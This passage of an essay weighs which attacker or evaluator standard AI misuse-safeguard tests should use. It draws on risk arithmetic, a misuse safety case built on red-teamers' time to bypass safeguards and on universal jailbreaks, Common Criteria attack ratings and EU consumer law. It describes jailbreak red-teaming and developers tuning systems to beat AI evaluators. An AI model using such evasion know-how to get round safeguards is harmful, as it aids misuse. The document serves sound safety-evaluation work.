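A company choosing between two writing assistants can ask typical users which they prefer. Medical and legal products also need specialists to check the answers, because lay graders miss factual errors.

### Adding up the risk

Some harms could come from many weak attackers or a few strong ones. Suppose 10,000 people with little skill each have a 0.01% chance of causing a serious harm with a model's help, and 100 skilled people each have a 2% chance. The expected number of successes is

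10,000 × 0.0001 + 100 × 0.02 = 1 + 2 = 3

Testing only the skilled group misses a third of the risk, and testing only the low-skilled group misses two-thirds. The average chance of success across all 10,100 people is only 0.03%, but if the attempts are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one succeeds.

The larger group's share is much harder to measure. A trial with 50 of the skilled people would have about a 64% chance of producing at least one success. A trial with 100 low-skilled people would almost certainly produce none, but that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, or about 300 successes among the 10,000. To rule out rates above 0.01%, the tester would need about 30,000 low-skilled participants, which is three times the size of the whole group.

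Copying can change the balance between the skilled and low-skilled groups. If a skilled person publishes a method that raises everyone else's chance of success to 0.1%, the low-skilled group's expected successes rise from 1 to 10. The tester also has to subtract the successes people would have had without the model. If the skilled group would have had 1.5 without it, the model adds only 0.5 for that group.

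*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) uses similar arithmetic in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. It multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success depends on how long an attacker persists, and safeguards reduce it by making the attack take longer. Suppose 50 people a year attempt an attack that takes 200 hours with an unprotected model, and 10% of those who put in the full time succeed. If all 50 persist, the expected number of successes is 5 a year. If safeguards add 300 hours and only 10 people would persist for 500 hours, the expected number falls to 1.

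To estimate the extra time, Clymer and colleagues propose hiring contractors with proven skill at evading safeguards and paying members of the public who succeed. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of harmful requests the model has fulfilled against the time spent. It then combines the curves into a distribution, so the fastest red-teamers' results aren't lost in an average.

The argument assumes that red-teamers are more competent on average than individual novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. This assumption may not be cautious enough, since the best of several thousand novices might outdo a typical red-teamer. The safety case also needs separate evidence that the model poses no comparable risk when skilled people use it, since they account for two of the three expected successes in the example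 with 10,100 people.

Clymer and colleagues address the unfinished test by continuing it after release. The red team keeps looking for new methods, including any sold on black markets, and the developer has to respond within a month if the estimated risk approaches the limit. In a simulation with illustrative figures, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared. Continued testing suits harms that take an attacker weeks or months, but not those that need only a few requests. Clymer and colleagues also warn that overly conservative tests risk "crying wolf".

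### How computer security rates an attack

Security testers have long had to state how strong an attacker a product must withstand. The Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating the security of computer products, do this by rating attacks. Their *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) gives points for five things an attack requires. The last two columns rate an invented attack.

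| Factor | Fewest points | Most points | Invented attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0: up to a day | 19: over six months | Six weeks | 7 |
| Expertise | 0: layman | 8: experts in several fields | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0: public | 11: closely guarded secrets | Public | 0 |
| Access to the product | 0: unlimited | 10: difficult | Less than a day | 1 |
| Equipment | 0: standard | 9: several custom-made kinds | Specialised | 4 |

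The total is 18, so the invented attack requires Moderate ability (14–19 points). The other levels are Basic (up to 9), Enhanced-Basic (10–13), High (20–24) and Beyond High (25 or more). A product that has to resist Moderate attackers would therefore fail, but one that has to resist only Enhanced-Basic attackers would not. In the second case the flaw is a *residual vulnerability*, a known weakness that only stronger attackers could exploit. This lets a tester finish the evaluation without claiming that nobody could break the product.

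The rating can fall without any change in the product. Common Criteria guidance notes that an attack needs less expertise once somebody distributes a tool for it. If a free program let a layman carry out the invented attack in an afternoon, the points for time and expertise would drop to zero. The total would fall to 5, and the product would fail at every level.

The European Union's rules for smartcards deal with copied attacks more directly. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has evaluators rate the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it. For the second rating, they assume that a different attacker has step-by-step instructions. ENISA calls this assumption a worst case, because rival criminal groups might not share a profitable method.

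Evaluators then add the two ratings, so the total doesn't show how much each contributed. An attack with 18 points for discovery and 2 for repetition gets the same total as one with 10 for each, although the first is far more dangerous once somebody publishes it. AI testers who borrow this method should report both ratings.

A pass shows little about attackers far above the chosen level. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from Sweden's certification body, asks evaluators to report residual vulnerabilities only in the next band up, since they typically won't recognise harder ones. Even evaluations at the highest level can miss flaws. One in the chipmaker Infineon's cryptographic software went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 such evaluations. The points are also rough judgements with no mathematical proof. But testers who use them have to say what kind of attacker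 the product can withstand, rather than only that no one broke it.

### The average consumer in European law

Consumer law needs a standard for how careful buyers should be before the seller is held responsible. The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005) usually uses the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". If a trader targets a particular group, such as children, the standard is the average member of that group.

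The European Union directive also protects a clearly identifiable group whose infirmity, age or credulity makes its members particularly vulnerable, if the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on them. Courts again consider the group's average member rather than its most gullible one. Under the directive, the average consumer test "is not a statistical test". Judges have to work out the typical reaction for themselves, so a survey in which 30% of buyers were misled wouldn't decide a case by itself.

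*Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) describes a recent dispute over how rational this consumer is. Italy's competition authority fined a bank €4.7 million for presenting loans and unrelated insurance as if they were one inseparable offer. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions. But it required authorities to establish that a practice materially distorted behaviour in the specific situation, and it still distinguished the average consumer from a "very credulous or naïve" one.

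Some scholars consider this benchmark a poor fit for digital markets, where a service can detect or even create an individual's weaknesses. Chatbots make this problem worse. If a sales chatbot strongly influences 5% of its users and they have no visible trait in common, both benchmarks could miss them, because the average consumer is barely affected and the 5% may not count as a clearly identifiable group.

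The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed in November 2026, may soon replace the directive. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would keep the directive's substance in a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty obligations on digital fairness. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions.

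### Compromises

Instead of the mean or the single best evaluator, testers can use a stated percentile, such as requiring a system to withstand the 95th percentile of evaluators. But if a million people might attack the system, 50,000 of them are above that level. A percentile is therefore better suited to harms that each person causes or suffers separately than to harms where one success is enough. It also needs a named population, because the 95th percentile of the public may be below the median professional red-teamer.

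Another option is to fix the evaluators' skill and budget. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a European standard that defines skill levels for evaluators and estimates how much work each task needs. For a new smartcard chip, ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing at the highest level. Such a test has a clear end, and another laboratory can repeat it.

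A test with a fixed budget can miss flaws that the public later finds, because the public has no limit on its hours. Suppose skilled attackers find a certain flaw once in every 5,000 hours of work on average. A 1,000-hour test will miss it 82% of the time, but 100,000 hours of attempts after release will almost certainly uncover it. The tester should report the result as resistance to 1,000 hours of skilled work, and the developer should compare that figure with the effort it expects from real attackers.

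Separate results for each skill level give decision-makers the most information. If they think the number of skilled attackers has doubled, they can double that group's contribution to the estimated risk without a new trial. Each result is less precise, though, because dividing 300 participants into three equal groups makes each group's margin of error about 1.7 times as large as the whole pool's. For safeguards against serious misuse, separate results with a fixed budget at each level seem like the best compromise because they provide the numbers needed to estimate risk.

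The last option is to use an AI as the reference evaluator. It can give every system the same test at low cost, and other laboratories can run the same version. Keeping an old version makes results comparable from year to year, but it may no longer represent the best attackers. A new version is a tougher test, but if a system then does worse, the evaluator might have improved or the system might have become weaker.

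Testers can avoid this confusion by running both an old attacker and a new one. Suppose last year's best AI attacker broke last year's system in 20% of attempts and breaks this year's in 10%, while the newest attacker breaks this year's in 40%. The system has become more robust, but attackers have improved faster, so its users are less safe than they were a year ago.

A developer could also tune its system to beat a known AI evaluator, and several AI evaluators may miss the same problems. Testers should therefore have skilled people examine some of the cases in which the AI evaluator finds nothing wrong. An AI evaluator is a poor substitute for human ones when the decision depends on how people react. For example, a bank that knows a detector catches 97% of AI texts still doesn't know how many of its customers will believe one.
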